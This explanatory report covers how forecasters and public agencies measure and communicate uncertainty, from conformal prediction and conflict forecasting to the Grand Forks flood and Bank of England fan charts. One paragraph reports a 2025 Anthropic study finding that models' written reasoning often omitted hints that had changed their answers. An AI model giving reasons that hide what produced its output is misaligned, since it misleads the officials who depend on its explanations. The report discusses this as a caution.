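"Like the other 99" means that the 100 cases are exchangeable, that is, putting them in a different order would not change how probable they are. If house prices have jumped since the calibration sales, the new house is not exchangeable with the houses sold earlier, and the guarantee no longer holds. An agency can also break exchangeability by accident. If it uses some of a pupil's school records to fit the model and others to calibrate it, the errors will look too small for pupils who are not in the data.

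The guarantee also holds only on average across all homes. A margin of $40,000 may be far too wide for small flats and far too narrow for mansions, yet still cover 90% of homes overall. More complex versions of the method adjust the width from case to case, but no version can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of home.

To apply the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 10% to a forecast of this type, an official can ask for the river level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. If that level is above the flood wall, the official should act. A two-sided 90% interval is less convenient because its guarantee does not specify how the remaining 10% divides between floods and low water.

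### When conditions change

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method was meant to produce intervals that contain 95% of outcomes. The tests covered familiar conditions, a mixture tilted towards less familiar ones, and conditions largely or wholly missing from the fitting data. The table shows the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals for five of the methods.

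| Method | Familiar | Tilted | Tilted, worst subgroup | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal, based on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |

Every method that always gave an answer fell well short of 95% under new conditions. The researchers found no method that was consistently best, but seven datasets are too few to show that none exists.

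The methods failed in different ways. Models built from decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their data. When they were fitted to buildings with up to 25% glazing, their intervals contained only 2% to 4% of the heating loads for buildings with 40% glazing. The Gaussian process's intervals could contain every outcome, but in one case they were twice as wide as the whole range of the data. The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but not nearly wide enough.

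One dataset, from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, closely resembles a public agency's problem. The researchers calibrated the sensor on measurements taken before December. On held-out hours from that period, the prediction intervals from the four methods they tracked contained 93% to 97% of the true carbon monoxide levels. Those tests did not indicate that from December to March the Gaussian process's intervals would contain only 69% to 74% each month, and a conformal method's 86% to 93%.

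One conformal method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. If there are too few of them, it returns an infinitely wide interval, which gives no usable prediction. This happened in 98% of cases on the five datasets where the new conditions lay outside the range of the old ones. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, but an agency that adopts such a method needs a plan for these cases, such as a safety margin or a review by a person. The finite intervals can also miss the outcome. For old concrete, 3% of the intervals were finite, and these contained the outcome 67% of the time.

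Milder changes are easier to correct for. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cases where the same groups appear in different proportions, such as when a clinic starts seeing more elderly patients. The method kept its coverage in tests on images and language. Corrections usually make the forecast less precise. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovered some of the coverage lost to a shift, but only by including more possible answers for each image.

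### Calibrated on average, wrong for a group

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 families a 30% chance of losing their home, and 300 of them do. The model looks perfectly calibrated even if the true risk was 20% for half the families and 40% for the other half. In that case, if a grant is worth giving above a risk of 35%, an agency that relies on the model will help nobody, although 500 families qualify. Wisconsin's dropout scores had a similar fault, since the same score corresponded to different dropout risks for White and non-White pupils.

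A model with a lower overall error is not necessarily safer. In a simulation, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) found that flexible models such as random forests often had smaller errors than a linear model but no less bias within subgroups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) checked models on US census and fundraising data. In most cases, its subgroup measure revealed miscalibration that a check on the whole population had not.

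Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. Methods for it have existed since 2017, but Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say in *MCGrad* that companies have rarely used them. Analysts often struggle to name the groups in advance, the methods can be slow on large datasets, and some worsen other aspects of performance. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, offer a method that finds the groups itself.

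Calibration is hard to check when there are few cases. If a model assigns a 30% probability to each of 10,000 people, chance typically moves the observed rate by about half a percentage point. In a group of 100, it moves the rate by about 4.6 points, so an auditor could easily miss a real error or find one that isn't there.

### Rare events

The same difficulty affects forecasts of rare disasters for the population as a whole. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of disaster on 100 occasions and no disaster occurs. That would be unsurprising if the true chance were 1%, but it would also happen about 5% of the time if the true chance were 3%. An official who acts when the chance exceeds 2% should act in the second case but not in the first. With one forecast a year, even 100 years of complete records would not settle which chance is correct.

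Forecasters can check the model's calibration on more common events of the same type, such as floods of 3 metres instead of 6. But it may not carry over to the largest floods, because they may have different causes.

### Incredible certitude

All these methods measure uncertainty on the condition that their assumptions hold. If the assumptions are wrong, the true answer can lie far outside the interval. A single model's interval also leaves out the disagreement between equally accurate models. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades criticising what he calls "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them.

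Manski's main example in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed US laws would cost. In March 2010, the CBO predicted that a health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter gave no margin of error, even though the law would change how millions of people, employers and doctors behaved. For the following decade, the CBO gave only a "broad range", from a quarter to a half of one percent of national income. Manski sees no reason to treat the forecast as certain for exactly ten years and uncertain after that.

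He counts the CBO's number as conventional certitude, a prediction that people accept without its necessarily being true. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, also lists five other practices:

- Dueling certitudes: experts make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions.
- Conflating science and advocacy: analysts choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want.
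- Wishful extrapolation: they apply findings to new conditions without good grounds.
- Illogical certitude: they make an error of reasoning.
- Media overreach: reporters publish findings too early or exaggerate them.

Manski proposes instead starting with assumptions that most people would accept and reporting the range of answers they allow. Suppose an agency surveys 1,000 former trainees. Of the 800 who reply, 480 have jobs, or 60%. If none of the other 200 has a job, the true rate is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 68%. Surveying ten times as many people would not narrow that range if a fifth still failed to reply. The agency can report 60% only by assuming that the people who didn't reply are employed at the same rate as those who did, which is often doubtful. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

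Manski argues that most ordinary people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask them to, and that officials are unlikely to be less capable. He is answering the usual objection to reporting uncertainty, which is that officials want a single number. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A more serious objection is that ranges that reflect the full uncertainty may be too wide to use, as the statistician William Cochran complained in 1977 about an early proposal for handling missing survey data.

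### Deciding with a range

Whether a probability range is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. With the earlier costs of 1 for protection and 10 for the loss, the threshold for protecting is 10%, and an official who knows only a range for the probability can compare that range with the threshold.

| Range for the probability | Expected loss without protection | Avoid the worst cost | Minimise the largest regret |
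|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 40% | 1.2 to 4.0 | Act | Act |
| 2% to 15% | 0.2 to 1.5 | Act | Do not act |
| 1% to 8% | 0.1 to 0.8 | Do not act | Do not act |

In the first and last rows, the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, so a more exact probability would not change the decision. In *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*, Saltelli similarly urges modellers to report how uncertainty in their predictions might change the conclusions.

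In the middle row, the choice depends on which further rule the official uses. An official who wants to avoid the worst cost will act, because protection costs 1 and doing nothing could cost 1.5. Manski often recommends minimising regret instead, which is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the same circumstances. Acting could turn out up to 0.8 worse than doing nothing (1 − 0.2), while doing nothing could turn out only up to 0.5 worse than acting (1.5 − 1), so by this rule the official should not act.

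If a planner can treat people differently, minimising regret often means dividing them between treatments. Suppose one job programme succeeds for somewhere between 40% and 60% of people, and another for between 30% and 80%. Putting everyone in the first could lower the success rate by up to 40 percentage points compared with the better programme, and putting everyone in the second could lower it by up to 30. Sending 57% of people to the second and the rest to the first limits the possible loss to about 17 points.

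Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that any decision implies a probability. In the table, minimising regret means acting when the midpoint of the range is above 10%, which is what an official who believed the midpoint would do. The result therefore depends heavily on where the analyst sets the ends of the range. An official who has good reasons to think one end is more likely should take them into account. Without such reasons, a range at least shows how much of the decision depends on judgement.

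In climate policy, many analysts have only scenarios. Several dozen groups run climate models, and Manski notes that nobody has been able to identify the best model from historical data. If 30 of 40 models projected severe warming in a region, that would not make its probability 75%, because the groups chose whether to take part and the models are not a random sample of possible climates. Manski and two colleagues therefore kept the models separate and looked for the emissions policy with the smallest maximum regret across them.

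## What have forecasters of armed conflict learned about useful forecasts?

Governments and aid agencies want to know about wars early enough to send mediators, move staff or stock food. Conflict forecasters have had to think about interpretability because the best models are often too complicated to understand, and about uncertainty because wars are rare but can kill enormous numbers of people. A leading public system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict each month in every country and, for Africa and the Middle East, in each grid cell about 55 km across near the equator.

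### Why a forecast of zero is hard to beat

Armed conflict kills nobody in most places and months, but it can kill thousands in others. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that 87% of monthly death counts for countries are zero, as are 99% of those for grid cells. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, when about 60% of countries had none.

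Suppose a district is peaceful in 90 months out of 100 and loses 101 people in each of the other ten. The table compares four forecasts by their average CRPS, which for a point forecast is the mean absolute error. The last two forecasts come from an example by Hegre and colleagues.

| Forecast for every month | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 10.1 |
| 10.1 deaths (the true average) | 18.2 |
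| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 101 | 9.1 |
| 50% chance of 0, 50% chance of 120 | 30.0 |

A forecaster who always predicts zero never warns anyone, yet scores much better than one who predicts the true average. The calibrated distribution scores best, but only slightly better than always predicting zero.

Different risks can also have the same average. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first might lead an aid agency to prepare a field hospital.

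In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues write that most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change on common measures, and that even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

### What the VIEWS challenge asked for

In 2023 the VIEWS team therefore invited researchers to forecast full probability distributions. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. For each place and month, a team could supply up to 1,000 possible death counts, which work like the scenarios in a hurricane ensemble. The teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only earlier data. In June 2024 they also submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025.

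The organisers ranked entries mainly by CRPS, with two further scores as a check:

- A version of the log score. The ordinary log score gives an infinite penalty if none of the 1,000 counts matches the outcome, so the organisers grouped counts into 11 ranges, from 0 to over 1,000, and added one artificial count to each. A complete miss then costs a lot, but not infinitely much.
- An interval score. This is the width of the forecast's 90% interval, plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A team therefore loses points for an interval that is needlessly wide, and many more for one that is too narrow.

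A committee that included a German foreign ministry official could also credit qualities that the scores don't measure, such as an original method.

### How well simple history does

The organisers also scored some very simple forecasts as benchmarks. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the same article, reports these averages for countries.

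| Benchmark | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.8 |
| The latest known count, with a little random variation | 158.2 |
| Random counts from any country over the past 20 years | 56.2 |
| The same country's last 12 monthly counts ("conflictology") | 49.4 |

Repeating the latest count did worst because of 2023, when it projected the very high death tolls of October 2022 onto a calmer year.

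Conflictology treats each of the last 12 monthly death counts as equally likely. According to PRIO, it was ahead of every entry for both countries and grid cells in February 2025, more than halfway through the real test. Anyone can understand this model, and its forecasts include uncertainty. But for a country that has been at peace for a year, it gives no chance of even one death. A model can therefore be easy to understand, give probabilities and score very well, but still be unable to warn of a new war.

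### What a more complex model adds

The strongest challengers on the grid were the models in Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. They combine large collections of decision trees in two steps:

1. One set of trees estimates the probability that anyone will die in a given cell and month.
2. Another set, fitted only to months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were violence.

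If the first step gives 3%, the forecast contains 970 zeros and 30 counts from the second step.

The next table compares the team's main model with a forecast of zero everywhere. The last column shows the results when the researchers reduce each distribution to its most likely value.

| Year | Zero everywhere (CRPS and absolute error) | Trees, full distribution (CRPS) | Trees, likeliest value only (absolute error) |
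|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.131 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.127 | 1.140 |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.228 |

The model's full distribution scored better than a forecast of zero every year, but its single most likely value scored worse than that forecast in 2018, 2022 and 2023. Most of the model's useful information was therefore in the probabilities, which a user given only a single number would not have seen. The distribution improved CRPS by 10% or more in the first three years but by less than 2% in 2021 and 2022, when a few extremely deadly events dominated the averages.

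The model is better at predicting where people will die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its counts were zero, yet a significant number of people died. Mittermaier and colleagues describe their prediction intervals as "still fairly wide" and suggest that future models could give no forecast when it would be too uncertain to be useful. Their models ranked first among the 2024–25 entries for grid cells, but that ranking compares only the entries, so it does not show whether they outperformed conflictology.

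The researchers also ranked their model against five benchmarks country by country. It came fifth by CRPS, because its forecasts always include a small chance of violence and so score slightly worse than a forecast of zero wherever peace holds. When they counted only countries and years with some violence, it came first. They reasonably argue that these cases matter most, but limiting the comparison to them also favours any forecaster who predicts violence everywhere, so an agency needs to see both rankings.

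### Can a conflict model also give its reasons?

The trees are a black box, and Mittermaier and colleagues found that logistic regression did two to three times worse on average at the first step. This gap is much larger than in most of the earlier comparisons on tabular data, although other interpretable models can do better than plain logistic regression.

Several teams tried to build models whose forecasts people could question. One entry, by Fritz, Dworschak and Mehrl, estimates the chance of violence in a country, then the chance in each grid cell within it, and then the number of deaths there. It also reports how much each input contributes. Another, ShapeFinder, searches for past sequences of deaths that resemble the recent one and averages what came next. An analyst can look at those earlier conflicts and judge whether they are comparable to the current one.

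*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares ShapeFinder with VIEWS on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS largely reproduced the previous year's pattern and predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells. ShapeFinder predicted this for eight cells, and it happened in seven. This single example, used to introduce ShapeFinder, illustrates a weakness in VIEWS but doesn't show how common it is.

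In *Taking time seriously*, Walterskirchen, Oswald and colleagues (2026) aim for forecasts that are accurate and interpretable and that convey uncertainty. They use a temporal fusion transformer, a neural network that produces a distribution of possible outcomes for each future month. It also gives every input an importance score and shows which past months most influenced the forecast. They report that the model outperformed benchmarks from an established early warning system on several measures and test periods.

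This is useful to an analyst, but it isn't an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. Knowing that last March mattered a lot is like knowing which part of a husky's picture a network used. The analyst still can't tell whether the events of March raised or lowered the forecast, or what would have happened if they had coincided with a ceasefire.

### What officials need from a forecast

According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments all use VIEWS forecasts, but the researchers seldom learn how because the subject is politically sensitive. This makes it hard to tell whether the forecasts improve decisions. Users are known to have difficulty putting a forecast in context without a baseline. For example, twelve expected deaths would be alarming in a country that normally has none, but encouraging in one that normally has 200.

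A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. A forecaster at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, started from the countries around Iran, where he counted about four changes of regime in 25 years, including the fall of Syria's government and a partial change in Lebanon. He put the base rate at 2% to 4% a year, which corresponds to four changes among four to eight countries over that period, and then raised it because of recent events. *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, argues that analysts usually want to know how often a crisis gets worse once troops are moving and leaders are setting deadlines, rather than how often a random pair of countries goes to war. The comparison should therefore be with past crises.

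Officials can argue about a base rate like this without any training in statistics. Someone who thinks Lebanon should not count can remove it and see the number fall. Officials can also question the factors behind a model's forecast if they can see them. For example, a diplomat who knows that reported violence fell because reporters left the area could discount a forecast that relies on that fall. Canada's defence department seems to want something similar, since its forecasting contest asks for machine-generated explanations along with the predictions.

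Local knowledge matters most before a war starts, when the models are weakest. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist (*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026) that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS, and only once strife is under way. He thinks the data often miss what triggers a crisis. For example, a change in how people perceive inequality may matter more than growing inequality.

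This is part of a long debate over how much theory should guide forecasts. Supporters of theory can argue that past deaths reveal little about a country at peace, so forecasters must rely on what researchers know about the causes of war. Sceptics reply that well-established causes have been poor predictors. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that no known combination of them is sufficient for war, and that structural conditions tend to change too slowly to indicate when fighting will begin. Theory can still help a forecaster choose which past crises to compare, even if it can't predict the timing.

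### How intelligence agencies express uncertainty

Intelligence analysts have traditionally expressed probabilities in words instead of numbers. In March 2026, *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reported that US intelligence had judged regime change in Iran unlikely, whether the war there was short or long. ICD 203, a US directive on analytic standards, defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20% to 45%. Without that definition, a reader might take the word to mean 5%. An official who would act if the probability were above 30% still could not tell from the range whether to act.

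*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), recommends that intelligence agencies add numerical forecasting to their existing methods, such as scenario planning and teams that argue the adversary's side. It presents numerical forecasting as a way to express uncertainty more clearly without replacing the analyst's reasoning.

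### Should a good record outweigh an explanation?

Some forecasters would say that officials should use whichever source has been right most often, since an analyst with a fluent theory of why a regime will fall may have no track record. Their best evidence is that newer forecasting methods have outperformed highly trained intelligence analysts, as fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* notes. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* also reports that complex, opaque models were perhaps the best individual tools for predicting deaths in the earlier VIEWS competition.

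But a good forecasting record may not persuade anyone to act. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two forecasting tournaments, one run for the US Director of National Intelligence. The study found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts. The lack of an explanation may be one reason, although officials also ignore well-explained advice.

A model's track record also has to be good evidence of its accuracy. The risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft released a war prediction model in May 2026, three months after the war in Iran began. *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (Naik, 2026) reports the company's claim that, in early January, the model would have put the probability of that war at 66%. The model's data end in 2022, but its developers could still have made choices that suited a war they already knew about. Verisk also says another of its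 models correctly predicted six of seven government collapses. To judge that claim, a buyer would need to know how many governments still in power the model had also predicted would collapse.

A model that forecasts monthly deaths in existing conflicts can build up a long record of published forecasts. New wars are too rare for a model to build up such a record, so officials have to rely more on judging whether its reasoning is sound.

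### A 20% chance that Iran's regime falls

In May 2026, The Economist asked RAND, an American think tank, to run its new AI forecasting system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, on Iran. Anthony Vassalo, who leads this work at RAND, called the system "the better crystal ball". It gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The system used no classified intelligence. RAND normally vets the inputs and outputs for government clients, but nobody did so for this forecast.

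RAND has published a method under the same name with Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, describe a process in which people combine scenarios with crowd forecasts:

1. Agree on the topic, the time frame and who will use the results.
2. Write several scenarios, break them down into drivers and visible signals, and turn the signals into questions that will have a clear answer.
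3. Arrange the questions in a map that links each one to its driver.
4. Feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and rethink them when an answer is surprising.
5. Brief policymakers, then repeat.

This process lets officials challenge a driver or a single question, not just the final number. It is unclear how closely the AI system follows this process. Naik says the system draws partly on the pooled opinions of people who are not experts on the subject, but neither he nor The Economist explains how the system reached 20%.

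This one forecast isn't enough to check whether the system is calibrated, because a single outcome can favour a higher or lower probability but can't show that 20% was right. If the regime survives the year, that outcome was slightly more likely under a forecast of 4% than under 20%. If the regime falls, that outcome was five times as likely under 20% as under 4%, but twice as likely under 40% as under 20%.

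A calibration check would take many forecasts, and even a large programme may have too few. RAND also ran a crowd forecasting programme, now closed, that scored 298 questions. If 30 of those had forecasts near 20%, chance would typically move the observed rate by about seven percentage points. A good result would also support only the crowd's forecasts, not the AI system's.

The question must also be precise enough for people to score the forecast. By March 2026, Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his late father as Iran's supreme leader. To score a forecast that the regime would be "replaced", people would first have to agree whether another such succession would count.

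Vassalo told Naik that the results should also show policymakers how sanctions or diplomacy would change the probabilities. These claims are even harder to test, because if the United States imposes sanctions, nobody will see what would have happened without them. So officials have little choice but to examine the reasoning behind the claims.

### Do written reasons show where a number came from?

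Many AI forecasting systems use language models, which can write a page of reasons for any probability. Officials should ask whether the forecasts are good before asking whether the reasons are true. Old questions are a poor test, because a newer model's training data may include the outcome. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) addresses this by constantly adding new questions. Professional forecasters beat the AI systems by a large margin in every season of Metaculus's live contests up to spring 2026, according to its *FutureEval* (2026). Claims that AI had caught up relied on questions whose answers were already known.

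The reasons a model gives for a forecast may also leave out what produced the number. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by slipping hints into exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. These rates may differ for newer models and for forecasts. But a forecasting model could similarly copy a probability from a betting market, then attribute it to protests and oil revenue without mentioning the market.

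Forecasters in RAND's programme wrote 183,752 rationales, but the published forecast combined many people's estimates, so no single rationale explains it. The rationales can still be useful because they contain claims about the world that an expert can check.

An official can treat a language model's reasons the same way, and can also test them, which is hard to do with a person's. If the model's output lists protests as the main reason for its 20% forecast, staff can remove the reports of protests and run the forecast again several times. If the answer stays near 20%, the protests were probably not the main reason.

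## What happens when officials publish their uncertainty?

In February 1997, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would peak at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, if the rest of the season brought normal rain and snow. The 1979 record was slightly lower, at 48.8 feet. The levees could hold back 52 feet of water, according to FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), so the town seemed to have three feet to spare. In early April a blizzard added one to three inches of precipitation, and the river eventually peaked at 54.35 feet.

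By 18 April levees were failing on both sides of the river. About 90% of the town's 52,500 residents left, and the flood damaged 83% of its homes. A fire destroyed 11 buildings. In its review, the National Weather Service put the damage in and around Grand Forks at $3.6 billion, though it attributed no deaths directly to the flooding.

### What 49 feet meant

The forecast was 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with a normal amount. The National Weather Service concedes in *Forecasting Methodology*, part of the same review, that these numbers did not help people judge the risk. The forecast gave no figure for a wetter spring than usual and no probability for any level.

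Many people took the two numbers as a minimum and a maximum, but the chance of the water reaching the higher one was closer to even. Across the river in East Grand Forks, the water had reached or passed the higher number in 6 of the 12 years with such a forecast between 1980 and 1997. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver puts the margin of error at about nine feet either way, based on earlier forecasts, and the chance of water topping the levees at about 35%. By the cost-loss rule, a household facing that risk should have taken any precaution that cost less than about a third of the loss it would prevent.

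Forecasters warned that their numbers were uncertain. But the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, the part of the review based on interviews with forecast users, found that many still thought the numbers were precise. Some treated the forecast peak as a level the river would not exceed, and some treated it as certain. Others allowed for an error of 2% to 10%, or roughly one to five feet. The 49-foot forecast was close to the level of a flood the town had already survived, so it reassured people who might otherwise have worried.

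The Weather Service repeated its forecast of 49 feet from late February until 14 April, which made the number seem more certain to the public even though the evidence behind it was changing. According to the agency's timeline, in early April, before the blizzard, the river model indicated a peak well below 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. After the blizzard, they kept citing 49 feet during the week or so they needed to assess the new snow.

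Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks, said ten years after the flood that residents would have been better prepared if the forecast had been more precise or had stressed its uncertainty (MPR News' *Lessons from the flood*, 2007), though this is hindsight and nobody can check it. Todhunter (2011) argues in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)* that forecasters communicated the uncertainty poorly, that decision makers misunderstood it, and that both concentrated on the most likely outcome without giving enough thought to the worst one.

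### How the Bank of England drew its uncertainty

The Bank of England had a similar problem with its inflation forecasts. From 1993 it published a line for the most likely path of inflation, inside a shaded band based on its average forecasting error over the previous ten years. Inflation could be expected to stay inside the band only slightly more than half the time. *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 article by Britton, Fisher and Whitley of the Bank, says that readers often mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower limits and paid too much attention to small changes in the line.

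In February 1996 the Bank replaced this picture with a fan chart. The chart starts from past inflation and spreads out into the future in shades of red. The darkest band has a 10% chance of containing inflation at any given date. Each pair of lighter bands adds another 10%, until the whole fan covers 90%. Inflation should fall outside the fan about one time in ten.

Forecasters need three things to draw a fan:

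- The centre is the most likely path for inflation.
- The width starts from forecast errors over the past ten years. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, can widen or narrow it if the future looks more or less uncertain than the past.
- The skew makes one side of the fan wider when the risks are greater in that direction.

To set the skew, staff work out how inflation would change under an alternative assumption, and the committee gives that alternative a weight. Suppose it gives a 20% weight to a surge in spending that would add one percentage point to inflation. The average forecast is then 0.2 points above the most likely one, and the fan stretches further upwards.

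The fan chart mixes a statistical record with the committee's judgement. An economist who disagrees with the judgement cannot easily tell how much of the fan's shape comes from that judgement.

### Why Bernanke wanted fan charts dropped

The Bank of England made very large forecasting errors when inflation surged after the pandemic, and it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that those of other central banks and British forecasters had worsened about as much. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those years.

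He objected more to how the Bank used its forecasts. The Bank relied heavily on one central forecast, which assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, even when the committee expected a different path. He recommended giving this forecast less prominence and publishing selected scenarios next to it, such as what would happen if energy prices rose sharply. He also wanted the Bank to eliminate its fan charts. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* quotes his view that they have "weak conceptual foundations" and get little attention from the public.

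The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 of his recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but said it would need to consider carefully whether scenarios could replace them.

Neither criticism means that the probabilities were wrong, because even a well-calibrated chart can fail if few people look at it. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared the Bank's fan charts with a statistical model and found that the charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth. The model did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

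### From fans to scenarios

In May 2025 Clare Lombardelli, the deputy governor for monetary policy, described the move towards scenarios as "quite a philosophical change" for the Bank. She argued that the Bank's focus on a single forecast had made policymakers look more certain than they were. In *Central bank communications and uncertainty*, Lombardelli (2025) calls fan charts a powerful picture of uncertainty, but says they do little to explain how and why the economy might depart from the forecast. A scenario can describe what might happen and why, and it lets policymakers show how they would respond.

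The Bank went further in April 2026, during an energy shock. Its report contained three scenarios, A, B and C, and no central forecast. The only recent precedent was in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic.

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended the central forecast in a speech that June, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that every scenario departs from some baseline, so an error in the baseline carries over into all of them. Scenarios also don't form a probability distribution. He warned that if a central bank gives no view of the most likely path, markets and commentators will supply their own. He also praised fan charts for acknowledging uncertainty and showing lopsided risks, and said the uncertainty remains even if the Bank takes the chart away.

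Taylor then worked out what the traditional method would have produced in April, and the result lay between scenarios A and B. He also mentioned a worry raised by Charles Goodhart, an economist and former committee member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios will take the middle one as the forecast. Anyone who did that in April would have picked B, which assumed a more persistent energy shock than Taylor's reconstruction did.

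A trade union preparing for wage talks can learn from scenario C how an energy shock might spread to other prices, but to decide how much protection to ask for, it also needs to know how likely C is. Bank staff had used options markets to place C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile, but that does not give the probability of the whole scenario. Taylor suggests that the Bank could publish some guidance on probabilities with its scenarios. This would meet both Lombardelli's objection to fan charts and Taylor's own objection to scenarios, though the committee's members would have to agree on the numbers.

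Taylor is less convincing when he says that households and firms need a central forecast to interpret the news. By his own account, the Bank's forecasts erred persistently in one direction between February 2025 and February 2026. He blames the assumptions behind them and wants better ones, but until the Bank improves its assumptions, a prominent central forecast may mislead people.

### The Bank's own experiment

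In July 2026 the Bank published *Anchors aweigh?*, a staff working paper that tested the format the Bank had agreed to abandon. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) first showed inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Each person saw five charts, selected from six formats.

The public found a point forecast easiest to understand, rating it 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the fan chart and a low of 3.3 for a speedometer-style dial. About 80% of the public could read off the most likely value in any format. How well people did depended much more on the format when they had to say how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range.

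| Format | Public: correct probability | Experts: correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | 50% | 80% |
| Speedometer | 42% | 65% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 42% | 29% |

A point forecast contains no information about this probability, and neither does a dot plot, which in this test showed nine people's separate forecasts. Yet more than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability after seeing one of these charts. About half also thought a point forecast conveyed little uncertainty, when the right answer was that they couldn't tell. Showing several forecasts together did not solve the problem, because people mistook agreement between forecasters for certainty about inflation.

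McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts work best overall, partly because people like them. But the speedometer scored slightly higher with the public on the study's combined measure of accuracy, and even with the fan chart, half of the public got the probability wrong.

### What happened when the forecast was wrong

The second part of the experiment followed people through a forecasting failure. The abstract gives 1,600 participants, but the analysis has about 1,600 observations and each person did the task twice, so there were probably about 800 people. They earned more money for more accurate answers. Each round went as follows:

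1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts, and predicted the next three years.
2. They saw the central bank's new forecast, either as a point forecast or as a fan chart, and could revise their predictions.
3. They learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the forecast by a randomly assigned amount, and could revise again.
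4. They saw an updated forecast in the same format and made their final predictions.

The researchers measured how closely people's predictions for the third year matched the central bank's. At the start, 65% of predictions were within half a percentage point of the bank's. That share rose to 90% after the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the forecast missed, and recovered only to 84% after the bank issued an updated forecast.

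The next table shows the difference the fan chart made. A miss is "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the third year.

| Stage | Predictions of people with a fan chart, compared with a point forecast |
|---|---|
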